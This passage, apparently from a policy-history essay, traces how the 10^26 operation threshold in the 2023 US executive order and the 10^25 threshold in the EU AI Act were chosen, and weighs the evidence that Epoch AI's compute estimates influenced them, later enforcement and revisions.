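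Policymakers who believe that computing power matters can still choose other ways to define which models a rule covers. A few days before the order, CSET compared ways of defining a "frontier" model, including a definition that would change as the field advanced and one tied to the severity of the risk. A survey by the law firm Cravath (2026) also lists test scores, revenue, numbers of users and numbers of parameters as options for legislators. Sevilla's team had shown that outsiders could estimate compute for many models, which may have made compute look more practical than the alternatives. No public document or participant's account records that this affected the choice.

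### The American figure

The closest match to the American number in the public record comes from Jeff Alstott of RAND, who testified to a Senate subcommittee on September 19, 2023, almost six weeks before the order. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023), he recommended security requirements for developers of powerful AI and suggested that these could apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, "several times larger than any AI system made before".

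Alstott was well placed to influence the order. He had worked on technology at the White House and the National Security Council. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had served in the same White House. According to records described in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), Matheny hired Buchanan into the administration. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) recounts a December 2023 Politico report that RAND had helped to write the order.

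Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, gave more detail in a letter to Matheny that the committee published (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He cited Politico's claim that Alstott and colleagues supplied "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4, which contains the threshold. He also noted that a RAND spokesperson described the work more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz was attacking the order, which he presented as a plan to control speech, and he demanded a detailed account of RAND's role. But Cruz and RAND agree that RAND advised the White House on the order before Biden signed it.

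Cruz also overstated the match when he wrote that the order "captures all six" of Alstott's recommendations. Alstott wanted the government to require security measures and independent assessments, and to be able to hold back unsafe models. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) points out that the order only required companies to report what they had done. Some of the numbers also differ. Alstott proposed registering clusters of more than 10,000 advanced chips. At a million billion operations a second each, 10,000 chips would deliver 10¹⁹ operations a second, and the order's threshold for clusters was ten times that. The order also set a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which Alstott's testimony did not propose.

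The drafters evidently didn't copy all of the testimony. They may have taken the 10²⁶ figure from it, or Alstott may have been repeating a number already in a draft that RAND was helping with. Either way, RAND is a much better-documented source for the figure than Epoch AI.

RAND could still have used Epoch AI's data. Describing a system as "several times larger than any AI system made before" requires some idea of the size of the largest earlier system. OpenAI had not said how much compute it used to train GPT-4, and Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, which puts the threshold at nearly five times GPT-4. That fits Alstott's description well. The two organisations also shared a major funder, and their staff would have had many chances to see each other's work.

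The table tests this claim, starting from an even chance that whoever chose the figure had used Epoch AI's data, directly or through someone else's paper. The percentages are rough judgements, and the calculation treats the three pieces of evidence as independent.

| Evidence | Chance if Epoch AI's data informed the figure | Chance if it did not | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The figure lies just above the largest model in the data | 80% | 60% | 57% |
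| Alstott suggested the figure without citing Epoch AI | 70% | 90% | 51% |
| Epoch AI's 2023 impact report does not list the order among its examples of influence | 60% | 90% | 41% |

The third row deserves some weight because Epoch AI said in that report that it had directly affected government policies, and an American executive order would have been its best example. But its staff might not have known of any influence on the order, or might have had to keep it confidential. The final probability is 41%, close to the starting one. Someone with different judgements could reach 30% or 60%, but neither would justify repeating the claim as a fact.

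The claim probably persists because the threshold fits the data so neatly. Heim and Koessler plot models from Epoch AI's data against the American and European thresholds. The American line runs above all the models, and the European line runs through the highest of them. The chart is useful for seeing which models the thresholds would cover, but it was published in 2024, after governments had settled both numbers, and it doesn't show how they chose them.

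### Would a different estimate have changed it?

Even if a drafter looked up GPT-4 in Epoch AI's database, the data may not have affected the threshold. If the drafters wanted the first power of ten above every existing model, any estimate for GPT-4 between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ would have led them to the same threshold. Epoch AI classes its estimate as low-precision, but the estimate could have been four times too low without changing the result, because a true value of 8 × 10²⁵ would still have been below 10²⁶.

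Half the estimate would have led to the same threshold as well.

Another estimate came from the forecasting site Metaculus, which opened the question *How many FLOPS will be used to train GPT-4* (Tamay, 2022) in January 2022, more than a year before GPT-4 came out. Its 43 forecasters estimated 1.3 × 10²⁵. The question closed on October 23, 2023, a week before the order, with an answer of 2.1 × 10²⁵. A drafter who had seen only this forecast would still have rounded up to 10²⁶.

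A narrower rule would have been more sensitive to errors in the estimates. If the White House had covered exactly the five largest models, or set the threshold at twice the compute of the current leader, a mistake in the estimate would have changed which companies had to report.

### The European figure

The EU's drafts are easier to trace than the White House's, at least until the last few weeks of negotiation. The European Commission's first proposal, in 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models. The European Parliament's version of June 2023 covered them without using a compute threshold. The 10²⁵ threshold came out of the closed negotiations that ended in December 2023.

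The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Recital 111, in the Act's explanatory preamble, treats compute as an approximation of what a model can do and lists which computation counts, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. The recital cites no research and does not explain the choice of 10²⁵.

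In its questions and answers on the Act, the Commission said that the threshold captured GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training compute, so the Commission must have relied on an outside estimate or on something a company told it privately. Epoch AI's estimate would have supported the statement about GPT-4, but so would any other estimate above 10²⁵.

Epoch AI's report for 2023 lists a consultation with the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's scientific service, which had been supporting work on the AI Act since 2020. If the consultation took place before December and covered training compute, Epoch AI would be more likely to have influenced the European threshold than the American one. The JRC's records could confirm the date and the subject.

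Other organisations may also have passed Epoch AI's research to the negotiators. ORCG's policy brief *Operationalising the definition of highly capable AI* proposes training compute as the main measure for a first threshold, and supports this with a graph of compute against performance by David Owen, a researcher at Epoch AI. Here an intermediary clearly added a recommendation to research that had none. An investigator would next need to find out whether any negotiator received the brief before the deal.

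### Where the evidence runs out

The table sets out the steps for both thresholds. "Recollection" includes press reports based on what participants said.

| Step | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers published data on compute before either rule | The 2022 paper and the database | Documents |
| White House advisers already thought compute was central | ChinaTalk interview, supported by Buchanan's 2020 article | Recollection and a document |
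| RAND suggested 10²⁶ before the order | Alstott's testimony | Document |
| RAND staff drafted parts of section 4 | Politico's reporting, with RAND's partial confirmation | Recollection |
| RAND or the White House took the number from Epoch AI's data | None in public | None |
| Epoch AI advised the Commission's scientists in 2023 | Epoch AI's own report | Document, but self-reported |
| EU negotiators used Epoch AI's estimate to choose 10²⁵ | None in public | None |
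| Epoch AI's director advised on how to apply and update the EU threshold | A study that the JRC published in 2025 | Document |

For both numbers, the chain breaks at the step where somebody would have turned data into a legal threshold.

### Rival explanations

AI companies could have supplied the idea, the number or both. OpenAI researchers did the work on scaling laws that impressed Buchanan, and people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft contributed to *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a proposal published three months before the order. LawAI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that several AI labs have supported a compute threshold. Companies also had a motive to prefer 10²⁶, because it left out every model they had already released. That motive is weak evidence that they proposed it, though, and a drafter who had never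 spoken to a company might have left out existing models to avoid a fight. Company input is a good explanation for why officials took compute seriously. It could also explain the number, but that is undocumented.

Academics and think tanks other than Epoch AI have a similar claim. The lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation* works at GovAI, and contributors came from more than a dozen other institutions. In Britain, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience urged the government to work towards mandatory reporting above a compute threshold. So many people recommended the same kind of rule that removing any one of them would probably have changed little. Some of them may have learned to measure compute in FLOP from Sevilla's papers, in which case they would have passed on Epoch AI's influence as well as competing with it for credit.

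The simplest explanation for the American number is that somebody wanted a round figure just above existing models. It accounts for the power of ten, for Alstott's description and for the order's instruction to update the threshold regularly. Later statements by legislators support it. ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* quotes a letter from Scott Wiener, the California senator whose 2024 bill used the same figure. Wiener called it "a clear way to exclude" many models that, on current evidence, could not cause critical harm. He was defending a number that Washington had already chosen, so his reasons may not have been the original drafters' reasons. (The article also describes 10²⁶ as operations per second, which confuses a total with a speed.)

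This explanation is compatible with the others. Somebody still had to know roughly how much computing power existing models had used. They could have asked a company, read a leak or opened Epoch AI's database, though rounding makes the source matter less.

### Measuring, enforcing and revising

Epoch AI's influence is much easier to document after governments set the thresholds than before. Applying a threshold requires knowing which models exceed it, and developers had mostly not disclosed how much computing power they used for training. According to Heim and Koessler, as of July 2024 only one model available in the EU, Inflection-2, had an officially reported figure above 10²⁵ FLOP. For GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Inflection-2.5, they relied on Epoch AI's estimates. Anyone else outside the companies who wanted to know which developers the AI Act would affect had to rely on similar estimates.

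The Commission then brought Epoch AI's director into the work directly. Between September 2024 and June 2025, the JRC ran a pool of 15 outside experts to help put the Act's rules on general-purpose models into practice. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) was one product of this work, and its four authors include Sevilla and Lennart Heim. The study recommends using the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and counting all computation that directly contributes to the finished model unless there is a clear reason to exclude it. It also proposes that developers notify the Commission when they commit resources to a training run, before the run begins.

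The study's editors say that the experts also gave input on the Commission's July 2025 guidelines for developers, so there is a documented channel from the experts to the guidelines. The study and the guidelines both describe how to estimate compute from the hardware a developer used or from the model's design. Sevilla and colleagues had set out these two approaches in 2022, and Heim and Koessler had recommended one of them to regulators. Engineers would have known both methods anyway, so the similarity alone is modest evidence. Together with the editors' statement, it makes some influence on the guidelines likely, though the editors stress that the study does not represent the Commission's position.

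By this stage the influence was no longer strictly indirect, because the researchers were recommending particular rules to the body that would apply them. That body had invited their recommendations, which made them closer to commissioned advice than to lobbying.

Their advice also shows how much revising a threshold depends on data. A regulator who wants to cover 10 to 20 models needs to know how many models exceed each possible threshold. In March 2024, Epoch AI found only a few models at or above 10²⁵. It has since projected how many models will pass various thresholds, using the EU's rule as an example. A threshold based on these counts would change if the counts were wrong, unlike the original choice of a power of ten.

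Regulators cannot tell from data alone which way to move a threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because developers can reach the same capability with less compute, but also a reason to raise it, because they bring smaller companies and universities above any given line. Heim and Koessler think regulators should raise the threshold if models above it turn out to be harmless. In any case, they think regulators should use it only as a first filter and test a model's abilities to decide what safeguards the model needs. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who then led the AI company Cohere's nonprofit research division, wrote in a July 2024 paper that existing thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", according to ABC News.

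### Thresholds in late 2026

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on January 20, 2025. Six months later xAI released Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates used five times the order's compute threshold. The federal government chose a different measure in its June 2026 order, which sets up a classified assessment of models' cyber capabilities, according to FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) considers this kind of benchmark a firmer basis than Biden's order, although the new order rules out mandatory licensing.

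The threshold of 10²⁶ operations remains in state law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Wiener's 2024 bill, which applied the threshold only to models that cost at least $100 million to train, but he signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53, in September 2025. SB 53 defines a frontier model by the same 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning, and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It also requires a state agency to recommend updates to its definitions every year. LawAI had advised a California working group to pair compute thresholds with other tools and to name a body to keep them current. The similarity may reflect LawAI's influence, but many others were giving similar advice. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and then amended to resemble California's law, also uses 10²⁶ and is due to take effect in 2027.

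State legislators most likely took the figure from the federal order, which had made it familiar. If Epoch AI's data informed the order, it also indirectly influenced the laws in California and New York. If it did not, the states' use of the figure is not evidence of the data's influence.

The EU threshold was still 10²⁵ operations in April 2026, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The 2025 guidelines added a lower threshold, treating 10²³ operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose. The Commission had suggested 10²² during its consultation. Epoch AI had been tracking models above 10²³ since at least 2024, but given the American case, two organisations choosing the same power of ten is weak evidence that one influenced the other.

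Enforcement lags behind the rules. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that no regulator has an independent technical way to check the compute developers report or to discover training runs they leave out. Outside estimates like Epoch AI's are one of the few checks available, but Sevilla said in a 2024 podcast episode, AXRP's *37*, that they often involve a lot of guesswork.

The EU threshold is a fiftieth of the computing power used to train Grok 4, so it covers many models that are not among the most advanced. The Act requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but contains no formula for this, and there are already calls to raise it to 10²⁶. The Commission would have to make the change through a delegated act, which comes with a published explanation. If that explanation relied on a count of models above each possible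 threshold, an investigator could check who produced the count and whether another source would have given a different one.
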